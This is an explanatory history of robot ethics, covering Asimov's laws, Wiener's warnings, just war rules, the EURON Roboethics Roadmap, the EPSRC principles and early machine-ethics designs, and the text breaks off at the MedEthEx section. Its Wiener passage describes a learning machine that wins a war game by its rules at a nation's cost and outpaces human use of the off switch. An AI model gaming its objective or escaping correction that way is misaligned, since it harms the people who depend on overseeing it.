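# Early robot ethics: what it was for, and why robots that kill became its main question

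## What robot ethics is, and what it inherited before 2000

Robot ethics is the study of how people should make, use and treat robots, and how robots should act. It covers both ethics for machines and ethics for the people who use them, which Anderson and Anderson keep apart in *Machine Ethics*. It became an academic field between about 2001 and 2009, but most of its questions are older. Its founders inherited a science-fiction writer's fictional laws, a mathematician's warnings, and a long tradition of argument about whom one may kill in war. They also inherited several words that engineers and philosophers use in different senses.

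### Robots, autonomy and agents

The word *robot* comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Karel Čapek popularised it with his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. In the 1950s engineers adopted the word for more mundane machines. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993) quotes a standard definition, "a reprogrammable multifunctional device" that moves material through programmed motions, which fits a factory arm. He also offers a looser description, a computer with elaborate inputs and outputs. Sensors detect something, the computer works out a response, and motors carry it out. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this description but arguably not the stricter one. Robot ethics needs the looser description because it has to cover machines such as sentry guns, which don't move material.

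To an engineer, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it does its job without a person steering it. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around chair legs while its owner is out is autonomous in this sense. A machine can have this autonomy for one function and lack it for another. For example, an aircraft may fly itself while a person fires its missiles. Moral philosophers, above all those who follow Immanuel Kant, use "autonomy" to mean self-government, the capacity to act on principles that one has accepted for oneself. A shop assistant who refuses to lie to a customer, although her manager has told her to, exercises this kind of autonomy, which a vacuum cleaner lacks entirely. Armies use the word in the engineer's sense when they call a weapon autonomous, so the label does not show whether the weapon could deserve blame.

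Causal agents and moral agents differ in a similar way. A causal agent is anything whose behaviour brings about a result, such as a dog that knocks over a toddler. A moral agent is someone whom others can hold responsible for the result, such as the owner who let the dog off its lead in a playground. In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Anderson (2005) says an agent is morally responsible for an action only if it intended the action and could in some sense have done otherwise. She thinks both conditions would be difficult to establish for a machine. She also points out that a machine might follow moral principles without anyone wanting to hold it responsible. The term *artificial moral agent* means a machine that chooses its actions partly by moral standards, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible for them.

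### Three ways a robot can kill

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the one-ton robot that normally fetched them was running slowly. The robot's arm struck him on the head and killed him instantly. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists him as the first person to die this way. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, say he was "reportedly" the first, and add that Kenji Urada died in similar circumstances at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1981. Williams's family sued, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the jury took two and a half hours to decide against the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries,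 and award the family $10 million. Williams's death was an accident, and nobody had meant the robot to hurt anyone. The robot caused the death but was not responsible for it, and the court held the manufacturer liable.

A robot could also kill because every option does harm. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, one of them will die whatever the doctor does. A driver whose brakes have failed may only be able to choose whom to hit. If a machine takes over either job, somebody has to give it a rule for choosing. The machine can then cause a death without malfunctioning, but killing is not its purpose, and everyone involved would welcome a way to avoid it.

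Killing may be a weapon's intended task, so a robotic gun can kill someone without any fault for an accident investigator to find. In the 2000s, people still did the killing, from a distance. In the opening chapter of Dabringer (2010), *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, John Canning and Gerhard Dabringer observe that armed drones mostly worked under remote control with a "man in the loop", and expect pressure for machines that use weapons autonomously. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve each use of force before it happens. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

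These cases overlap. An autonomous weapon can malfunction, and forced choices will arise whenever bystanders are near a target. Better engineering is the obvious response to Williams's death, but it would also make a weapon better at killing, and it does not settle whether a machine should have killing as its task. Whether people may ever give a machine that task, and under what conditions, became the main question of robot ethics and is the subject of this history.

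### Asimov's laws

The best-known early answer was "never". Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot has to do what people tell it, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot has to keep itself intact, unless that would break either of the other two.

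Asimov wrote his laws of robotics to generate plots, and Clarke concedes that analysing them as engineering may seem unfair, but he justifies it on the grounds that engineers had read them. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. As late as 2009, Peter W. Singer remarked in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that the laws seem to come up whenever people discuss robots and ethics.

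In "Runaround", a conflict between two of Asimov's laws shows why they do not work as a design specification. Explorers send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place where gas threatens to destroy the robot. As Tom Sorell retells the story for Robohub, Speedy retreats from the gas to save itself, turns back towards the selenium to obey the order once the threat recedes, and ends up going round in circles.

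If the laws were a strict ranking, this deadlock would not occur, because the Second Law outranks the Third and Speedy would walk into the gas and perish. Asimov gets his deadlock by giving the laws *strengths*, so that a strong tendency to self-protection can balance a weakly worded order. Suppose the order pulls the robot forward with a constant force of 3, and the danger pushes it back with a force of 30/*r* when it is *r* metres away. Beyond ten metres the pull is stronger and the robot advances, while inside ten metres the push is stronger and it retreats. At ten metres the two forces cancel, and the points at that distance form a circle.

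An engineer therefore has to choose between ranking the laws strictly and giving them different strengths. Under a strict ranking, a casual errand can destroy an expensive machine. If the laws have strengths instead, someone has to set the numbers, because the laws don't include any. In the story, the explorers break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger, so that the First Law overrides everything else. This works well as an ending, but endangering people would be a terrible way to maintain real robots.

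Conflicts within the First Law are harder to resolve, because ranking the laws does not help. In Clarke's example, two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, so it must let the other come to harm. In later stories, Asimov tries an arbitrary choice in one place and a count of the people at risk in another, but the law as written contains neither rule. It also gives no way to weigh a probable small injury against an improbable grave one. The law's wording is unreliable too. In one story, a robot obeys an order to add a chemical to a glass of milk, and a second robot, unaware of this, serves the milk to a man, who dies. Neither robot knowingly injured anyone. The clause about inaction, by contrast, demands too much. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, points out that it might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm.

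Clarke tried to write down the extra laws implicit in Asimov's plots, and the list kept growing. One law stops a robot from acting unless the laws govern its actions, another stops it from helping to build robots that are free of them, and others settle which robots take orders from which. He concluded that any real set of laws would have to rest on ethics as well as engineering, and that the political process of agreeing on one would probably yield "fuzzy generalities" rather than something a programmer could implement. That prediction also applies to later attempts to write rules for robots, since it does not depend on anything specific to Asimov.

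Anderson objects to Asimov's laws on moral grounds. Her example comes from his story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot named Andrew to dismantle himself. The Second Law requires him to obey, the Third Law, which tells him to protect himself, gives way to the Second, and the First stops him from fighting back in case he hurts them. Anderson argues that if a robot like Andrew has moral standing, the laws make him a slave and are immoral. She rejects the laws even if he has none, borrowing Kant's argument that people should not be cruel to animals, even if they owe the animals nothing, because such cruelty hardens them towards other people.

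The first half of this argument is strong for a robot like Andrew. The second half depends on a claim about human psychology, which Anderson illustrates with a scene from the same story, where the bullies then insult the man who comes to the rescue. She accepts that the argument is stronger the more a robot resembles a human being, so it has very little force for a welding arm. The laws also bind only robots. They leave a robot unable to resist abuse, but they don't strictly give anyone permission to abuse it.

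For the history of armed robots, the most important feature of Asimov's laws is that the First Law rules out a robot soldier. The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders, including an officer's command to fire, but not when obedience would injure a human being, and the First Law makes no exception for enemies. Asimov did not always keep to this rule. In some later stories a robot may harm one person to save a greater number, a justification that could also be offered for killing in war. In another, the robots realise that the laws protect only those whom the designers have defined as human, so a definition based on accent or skin colour would leave everybody else unprotected. His fictional Department of Defense suppresses a project for the perfect robot soldier for a different reason, fearing that a machine with enough discretion to fight well would not tolerate foolish commanders.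 The First Law as written still rules out robot soldiers, so anyone who wants an armed robot has to give up that law and propose a replacement.

### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about real machines and was concerned with war from early on. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he warned that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He wrote that people should let a machine decide their conduct only if they have examined the laws of its action and know that it will act on principles they accept. A machine that learns offers no such assurance. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how people could lose control of a machine even when they have the power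 to intervene. They steer by feedback, and if the machine works faster than they can follow, they may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late. It follows that an off switch gives a person very little control without the information and time to use it. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such machines would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the nation's survival. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described a motive for handing such decisions to machines. People like to place the responsibility for a terrible decision elsewhere, on chance, on superiors or on a device with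 "a presumed objectivity", much as a firing squad loads some of its rifles with blanks.

### Killing under rules

Unlike Asimov's First Law, the moral and legal tradition on war allows some killing. Just war theory is the body of moral argument about when and how people may fight wars. The laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, turn much of the "how" into binding rules on whom and how one may attack. Most of the later debate about robots concerns two of these rules. *Distinction* means that attackers may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. *Proportionality* means that the civilian harm attackers expect to cause must not be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect.

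Suppose a mortar crew is shelling a town from the edge of an orchard where a farmer is picking apples. Under the principle of distinction, the town's defenders may aim at the crew but not at the farmer. They know that any shell large enough to stop the mortar will probably kill him too. Most people would judge that one expected death is not excessive when a town is under fire, so the defenders may shoot. Now suppose the crew has run out of ammunition and twenty apple-pickers have joined the farmer. The crew is still a lawful target, but the same shot would almost certainly be disproportionate. If the crew then surrenders, it is no longer a lawful target.

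Distinction depends largely on recognising who someone is and what they are doing, which is hard when fighters dress like farmers. Proportionality requires the attacker to compare lives with military gain, though the two share no common unit, and to do so before the attack, based on what he can reasonably expect. Only civilian harm counts as harm here; putting enemy fighters out of action counts towards the military advantage.

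Canning and Dabringer report that most of the ethical concern about armed robots is over their ability to tell lawful from unlawful targets, followed closely by concern over "unnecessary suffering", which they describe as collateral damage. Lawyers usually separate those two issues. The ban on unnecessary suffering protects enemy soldiers from needlessly cruel weapons, while incidental harm to civilians falls under proportionality.

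## How roboticists founded the field, 2001–2010

Engineers who built robots founded the academic study of robot ethics. Their main organiser was Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist. According to *The Pransky interview*, he led underwater robot expeditions in Antarctica, and in 2000 he founded Scuola di Robotica, a Genoa association that teaches young people and the public about robots. Between 2001 and 2006 he and his colleagues, many of them Italian, Japanese or American, held a series of meetings, named their subject and wrote a 42-page guide to it, with about one page on military robots.

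### From Tokyo to Genoa

In 2001 Italian and Japanese roboticists held a workshop at Waseda University in Tokyo on humanoids, robots with a human shape. José María Galván, a theologian from Rome, spoke there about the ethical side of technology, which he called "technoethics". He had been working with Paolo Dario, who ran a robotics laboratory in Pisa. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, quotes Dario's view that the engineer's job had changed. Engineers used to build industrial robots for trained specialists, and now they had to build robots that could cooperate with anybody. (Veruggio elsewhere dates Galván's paper on the subject to 2002, so the word may be a year younger than this account suggests.)

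Veruggio recalls in a conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, that he coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. He used it to mean the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, which is only one part of robot ethics. He hoped the word's similarity to "bioethics" would help it catch on.

He launched it officially at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, where Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, spent his last years. According to the organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), Hirochika Inoue led a Japanese delegation, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech came from the United States, and the President of Italy sent a telegram. Several talks on the second day were about robots for medicine and for helping disabled and old people. Two proposals made at the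 closing round table were later acted on. Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society of the IEEE, an international engineers' association, proposed a committee on the subject, and Henrik Christensen, who coordinated EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, proposed a workshop.

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to the two days of debate and found three attitudes among the roboticists. Some regarded their work as purely technical and felt no moral or social responsibility for it. Others asked whether a robot would behave well by the conventions of their own society, for instance by treating people respectfully or helping the old. In his summary, Veruggio cautions that these were the conventions of today's industrialised countries. A third group, thinking about the long run, wondered whether rich countries should develop robots differently so that poor countries would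 benefit too. Veruggio gives no numbers, so it is hard to know how common indifference was, even among people who had chosen to attend an ethics conference.

A few weeks later, on 25 February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. It said that the next generation of robots would live alongside people as partners, assist them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The participants also called for standards, and for public bodies to adopt robots so that others would follow. The declaration was closer to a mission statement than a code, because it predicted what robots would do and prohibited nothing. Even a company that made armed robots could have signed it by arguing that its products contributed to peace.

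Veruggio thought that Japanese mythology lacked the European theme of machines that rebel, and that the roboticists should take such differences into account. But some Japanese comics do depict ethical conflicts between humans and robots. Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, reproduces the abstract of an article by Stefan Krebs about these conflicts, with Astro Boy as the main example.

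The IEEE's robotics society set up its committee in 2004, with Dario, Arkin and Tanie as members. They ran a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005, where Veruggio announced that EURON would pay for a longer meeting in Rome that October. The meeting took place in Genoa instead, from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and produced the Roboethics Roadmap.

### Ethics before the disaster

The founders wanted roboticists to face the ethics of their work before a disaster forced them to. Veruggio told the Barcelona workshop that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had confronted the consequences of their research only "under the pressure of dramatic and troubling events". By then the public was angry, and people in many countries wanted to halt applications of the research or control them tightly. If roboticists started early, they could develop the ethics of robotics while they developed the robots.

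Two well-known warnings had made this seem urgent. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, spoke repeatedly against thinking machines that could copy themselves uncontrolled. Veruggio also cited an optimist, J. Storrs Hall, who argued that if people can build machines more moral than themselves, they have a duty to do so.

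Veruggio and his colleagues took neither side. In Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, one roboticist in their circle took Joy to be demanding an end to all robotics research, which the founders never proposed. They adopted the precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against serious threats to health or the environment before scientists have fully proved the cause, but added the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini's remark that precaution should not paralyse science. Roboticists had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but that does not make it wrong.

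The comparison with nuclear physics has weak points, though. The Roadmap claimed that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with dramatic situations. But robots had already killed Robert Williams and Kenji Urada in their factories, and Veruggio himself had reminded the Barcelona workshop that "intelligent" weapons kill people. If the founders' aim was to prevent a disaster caused by weapons, they were already late. Early debate also doesn't guarantee prevention. In June 1945 a group of physicists under James Franck urged the American government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning, but it did so two months later. Early discussion helps when the participants can also decide what to build, which is more often true of engineers at a toy company than of engineers who work for an army.

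### What the Roadmap covered

The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) drew on contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. Veruggio called it preliminary and would not present it as a declaration of principles, since nobody had authorised the Genoa group to issue one.

The contributors limited the document's scope in two ways. They covered only what they expected to arrive within ten years, which excluded robots with consciousness, free will or a claim to rights. They also studied "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users" rather than any ethics that someone might build into the robot itself.

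Veruggio gave several reasons for the second decision, and they don't all support the same conclusion. In the Roadmap he treated moral machines as premature, a reason that, on a ten-year horizon, held only until 2016. In a column for The Engineer he argued that robots cannot have ethics because only a person with free will can. This argument has no time limit, but it proves less than he needed. It may show that nobody can blame a robot, but designers would still have to give the robot rules for how it treats people, just as a lift without free will needs a rule about when to close its doors. Finally, he argued that nobody could sensibly put ethics into a robot's control system until society had settled the human questions, which conceded that somebody would eventually try.

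The contributors sorted robots into eight areas and listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each.

| Area | Examples | A problem the contributors listed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Companions, museum guides | People confuse the real with the artificial |
| Advanced production systems | Factory arms, assembly lines | Workers lose their jobs |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Cleaners, babysitters, helpers for the old | Nobody knows who is liable for misbehaviour |
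| Network robotics | Teams of robots linked online | Hackers break in |
| Outdoor robotics | Mining, farming and space robots | Someone converts a civilian robot for war or terrorism |
| Health care and life quality | Surgical robots, artificial limbs | A breakdown during surgery may kill the patient |
| Military robotics | Autonomous tanks, robot soldiers | Learning makes the machine unpredictable |
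| Edutainment | Toys, teaching kits, robotic art | Children lose touch with the real world |

Under military robotics, the contributors listed intelligent weapons such as missiles, torpedoes and unmanned aircraft. They also expected humanoid robots that could replace human soldiers one for one in city fighting, and "superhumans", human soldiers wearing powered exoskeletons. They named four benefits: superior force, fewer deaths in the army that has the robots, better performance from enhanced soldiers, and unemotional behaviour that might be "more ethical" than that of humans. They objected that robots cannot cope with the disorder of a hostile place, that machines that learn are unpredictable, and that it is hard to decide who is liable for a crime. They also worried about the psychological strain on people who serve beside robots, the difficulty of telling robots and humans apart, and the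 stress and dehumanisation of enhanced soldiers.

The lists briefly state arguments that later filled whole books, such as the idea, developed in Arkin's research, that a robot without emotions might fight more ethically than a soldier. But the lists are oddly one-sided, because they include the robot army's own losses and leave out the deaths of civilians on the other side. The contributors' recommendations were mild. They wanted public debate, more critical thinking among scientists on military projects, and working groups on compliance with international rules, but did not propose banning any weapon.

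In the introduction, however, Veruggio wrote that some problems were urgent and serious enough for "a focused and tailor-made investigation", by which he meant more than a page of bullet points. He named military robots and their possible use against populations that have no such technology, along with terrorism and implants. He may have been leaving the military question to a separate study, or he may have been explaining why the group had concentrated on human beings. The second reading fits a later interview, where he makes the same remark just after saying that human rights should come before robot rights.

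### Robot pets, care, privacy and work

The more immediate worries in these years concerned robots in homes. Sony had sold over 150,000 of its AIBO robot dogs by the time of the Roadmap, and some people hoped that such pets would comfort lonely old people. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow called this hope misguided. He argued that owners get most of the benefit of a robot pet only if they mistake it, at some level, for a real animal, so a company that sells one as a companion encourages them to deceive themselves. One can reply that people cry at films without believing them, but this reply is much weaker for someone with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the pet is a robot.

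Robert and Linda Sparrow made a more practical argument in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They expected care homes under financial pressure to use robots to save on staff. A resident whose only visitor on some days is the cleaner would then lose that visit to a robot vacuum, however well it cleaned. This objection applies even if no one is fooled, though a home could in principle spend the savings on more conversation. The Sparrows thought that unlikely, and given the budgets of care homes, they were probably right.

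Roboticists conceded some of this. The Georgia Tech roboticist, who had worked with Sony on AIBO for almost a decade, admitted in his essay that designers use psychological models to reach people's emotions without their noticing. He compared this to advertising and cinema, but accepted that a physical body adds something that troubles philosophers. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* is an interview with Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto in Dabringer's collection. Veruggio said that when a robot displays an emotion, only the human feels one. He proposed marking such differences with an asterisk, so that a robot would have "intelligence*". The asterisk never caught on, but it would have prevented some of the misunderstandings over words like "autonomy". Operto added that designers who give robots faces and gestures may copy stereotypes of race, gender and class into them.

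Privacy came up wherever a robot would share someone's home. A robot that reminds an old man to take his pills has to keep track of when he takes them, and his daughter, doctor and insurer might all want to see the record. The Roadmap recommended encryption and passwords, which keep out strangers but don't settle whether the daughter, doctor or insurer should have access.

They expected robots to take jobs and recommended retraining. The Georgia Tech essay goes further and describes what might happen if labour cost almost nothing. People might all live in leisure, or they might become so dependent on robots that they could no longer manage without them. Veruggio also worried about dependence, and told the Barcelona workshop that addiction to robots could do more harm than addiction to television or video games. He offered no evidence for this, and little existed in 2005.

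### From questions to codes

In 2007 the press reported that South Korea was drawing up an ethical charter for robots, and Japan was studying guidelines. Veruggio welcomed the Korean project in The Engineer but expected it to take a long time. He wrote that a charter has to contain answers, and roboethics was still "identifying the real questions".

In 2009, two American researchers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, offered some answers in the form of three laws modeled on Asimov's. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* reprints them. The first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. The third requires it to protect itself, but only as long as it can hand over control smoothly. This condition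 addresses Wiener's worry that people will use an off switch too late.

The best-known code came from Britain. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of the country's engineering research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities invited a group of engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists to a retreat. They came away with five principles. In the short form that Alan Winfield gives, and in paraphrase:

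1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with people's rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are artefacts, and their makers should not use a deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users.
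5. For every robot, it should be clear which person is legally responsible.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a member of the group, explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that they intended the first three principles to correct Asimov's laws. The British principles address the people who make and use robots, whereas Asimov's laws give orders to the robots themselves. She also recalls that the academics agreed almost unanimously that their greatest worry was how eagerly people identify with machines. A company or a government could exploit this by presenting the robot as the responsible party. The second and fifth principles rule out that excuse, and the fourth answers Sparrow's complaint about robot dogs, at least for vulnerable owners.

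The first principle is much weaker than it looks. It replaces Asimov's First Law, which rules out robot soldiers, with a rule that allows them. Any government that wants an armed robot will claim that national security requires it, so the exception covers most of the robots that the principle would otherwise forbid. The word "primarily" leaves another gap, because the principle does not cover a patrol robot that somebody later fits with a gun. Above all, the principle restricts what a robot is for but not how it decides, so it would stop a company from selling a remote-controlled gun to private buyers while letting an army field a machine that picks its own targets. In *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2017) argued against the principle on ethical and legal grounds, with security and armed conflict in mind.

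In 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide for manufacturers on the ethical design of robots, and it revised the guide in 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe*, the original guide repeats the rule against robots designed solely or primarily to kill or harm. The article mentions no exception for national security. Under the guide, robots also should not be able to deceive people, and a human must always be responsible for what a robot does. Manufacturers are not required to follow the guide, which costs £158.

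Safety standards go into more technical detail. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, in 2014 and a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. So an engineer in 2026 can look up how to keep a factory arm from crushing someone or a care robot from dropping a patient. These standards are little help for armed robots, and ISO 13482 expressly excludes military robots.

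### Machines that learn

A human-centred ethic is easiest to apply when engineers can foresee what a machine will do. If a factory robot has no safety sensor, somebody decided to leave it out. When a machine learns from experience, its behaviour is harder to trace to a person's decision, and one might object that Veruggio's approach doesn't adequately address such machines. Suppose a care robot has learned, over months in other people's homes, where families tend to keep their medicines. In a new home, it brings an old man his wife's heart pills. No programmer told it to do that, and the tests may never have shown that it would.

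The Roadmap's contributors expected that learning would sometimes make robots behave in ways their designers could not predict, and they listed unpredictability as a problem for humanoids, home robots, robot teams and weapons. Late in 2006, *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) presented the Roadmap's approach in a journal issue on ethics and robotics. In the same issue, Dante Marino and Tamburrini examined how far anyone can predict or explain what a learning robot does, and how to assign responsibility for any damage it causes.

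Veruggio's side can answer that people still decide whether to release a learning machine, where, and within what limits, just as a dog owner who can't predict everything the dog will do can still keep it on a lead. The Roadmap recommended that operators be able to restrict a robot's autonomy when its correct behaviour "is not guaranteed", and that robots carry serial numbers and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. In the pill case, the makers could have required the robot to check with a nurse before handing over any medicine. The recorder would show which cupboard the robot opened, though not necessarily why.

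This answer is good but incomplete. Nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning, so a rule that requires such a guarantee would restrict the autonomy of every such machine. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable for each task, and the Roadmap contains no method for that. It also does not help with forced choices, where a designer who fully accepts her responsibility still has to work out whom the robot should help first.

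Veruggio later accounted for such procedures. In *Roboetica* (2015), a set of lecture slides, he distinguished roboethics from machine ethics (the code of conduct that designers put into a robot) and from the morality of an imaginary robot with a conscience. He assigned the content of the code to roboethics, because the designers are morally responsible for what the robot does. The objection therefore succeeds against the Roadmap, which set the robot's own rules aside, but not against a human-centred ethics that treats those rules as another thing people have to decide.

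Veruggio was stricter about weapons. In the interview with Operto, he argued that nobody can forecast every decision of a robot that learns and acts on its own, and that the robots of the time could not recognise bystanders as reliably as people can. He admitted that keeping a human in the loop may make a robot respond too late, but he concluded that only humans may decide the fate of other humans, because only they can bear moral responsibility. He also concluded that no country should grant robots a "license to kill" without an international debate.

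In the same interview, Veruggio also made a looser recommendation, which he took from a European research project called Ethicbots. It would give people the highest rank in the chain of control that an analysis of costs and risks allows. An army could cite that to remove the human whenever waiting for approval was too risky. By 2015 Veruggio was stricter, writing in his slides that people must decide whether a fully autonomous robot may kill a human at all before discussing when, how and where. His own answer was no.

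## Building ethics into the machine, 2000–2026

Veruggio's Roadmap left out ethics built into the robot itself, but other researchers wanted to build it. *Machine ethics* is the project of giving machines procedures for making morally acceptable decisions. Its researchers saw a robot ethic as software rather than a code for engineers. When Wallach surveyed the subject in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), it still had several names, including "machine morality" and "artificial morality", and researchers had started only a few experiments.

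The case for building ethics into robots is that a robot working alone will face choices it cannot avoid when no person is there to make them. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opens with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one.

### Which moral theory?

The project of building ethics into machines began before it had a name. At a workshop in Florida in May 1991, the computer scientist James Gips considered what a programmer could do with each of the main moral theories. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behave more like ethical people.

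Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results. A consequentialist robot needs a description of its situation, a list of possible actions, a prediction of each action's outcome, and a score for each outcome. Gips wrote the score as Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, where *pᵢ* measures how well person *i* fares and *wᵢ* is the weight given to that person. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

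Suppose a household robot has a free hour. It can cook for its owner, who would gain 3 units of well-being, or clear snow for two neighbours, who would gain 2 each. If everyone's well-being has equal weight, the robot clears the snow, by 4 units to 3. If the owner's counts double, it cooks, by 6 to 4. The formula doesn't determine the weights, and a company would struggle to sell a robot that gave its owner no extra weight. The formula also doesn't provide a way to measure well-being, and Gips thought that measuring happiness so that it could be added up was a "tremendous problem".

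Deontological theories judge the action itself, and Gips found them more promising. He suggested starting from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Don't kill" and "Keep your promise". But rules can conflict, as Asimov's do. The usual remedy comes from W. D. Ross, who treated rules as *prima facie* duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. This requires a way to decide which duty is weightier. Gert's test was whether an impartial rational person could publicly allow an exception to a rule. Gips called this reasonable but "tough to implement".

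The remaining tradition, virtue ethics, comes from Aristotle and concerns character, which people acquire by practice. Gips thought this resembled the way neural networks learn from examples instead of stated rules. Few people pursued the idea. Almost three decades later, Bench-Capon's *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* reported many programs based on consequentialist and deontological ethics, but not on virtue ethics.

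### The moral Turing test

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked how to tell whether such a machine worked. They adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. In their version, the conversation is only about morality, and the machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than they would by guessing.

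This approach is attractive because nobody has to settle what morality is first. In an interview in Dabringer's collection, Allen said that he and his colleagues did not want to prejudge that question, and that people agree surprisingly often on practical ethics. Kantians, utilitarians, Christians and Buddhists, for example, all think it wrong to stab a stranger sitting beside them on a train.

But a conversation about morality mainly tests whether the machine can talk well about it. A carer who steals from a confused patient can answer questions about whether stealing is wrong as well as an honest carer can, and possibly better. A guide dog behaves admirably but would fail the test because it cannot talk. A machine could also fail because its greater patience and fairness distinguished it from the human.

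Allen, Varner and Zinser saw the problem and suggested a second version, in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without details that would reveal which is which, and chooses the one that behaved worse. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person. This test is better because it judges conduct, but somebody has to decide which actions to describe. The standard is also too low for some jobs. A robot nurse could match human nurses on average and still poison somebody once a year. The test still has supporters, and Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, was exchanging papers with its critics in 2025.

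### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

In *Artificial morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) turned from testing machines to building them. They set designers the goal of making artificial agents "act as if they are moral agents", which leaves open whether the machines really are. They described two basic strategies, top-down and bottom-up, and a hybrid of the two.

Yale Scientific illustrates the choice with a robot that looks after old people and a patient who refuses her medicine. Top-down designers begin with principles and turn them into instructions. They might program the robot never to force or trick the patient, to remind her again after an hour, and to call a nurse if she misses two doses. Anyone can read these rules and object to them. The rules work well when the robot's tasks are simple enough for its designers to foresee every situation, but less well if the patient refuses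 a pill because it is the wrong colour and the pharmacy has made a mistake.

In a bottom-up design, nobody writes the principles down. The designers might instead give the robot records of what experienced nurses did and reward it for doing the same. It could then learn to stop and check when it sees an unfamiliar pill, but it could also pick up busy nurses' habit of crushing pills into difficult patients' yoghurt. Since the habit isn't written anywhere in the program, an inspector can't remove it by deleting a line.

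A hybrid combines both strategies. The designers prohibit hidden medicine outright, and the robot learns from experience when and how often to remind the patient. Allen favoured hybrids, and for this task there seems little reason to choose a pure version of either strategy. The difficult part is deciding what to fix and what to leave to learning. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a component meant to block an armed robot's unlawful use of force, relies mostly on fixed rules.

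### MedEthEx

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, the philosopher who objected to Asimov's laws, built a hybrid for almost the same problem. They and Chris Armen described it in *MedEthEx* (2006). The program advises health workers on one kind of dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

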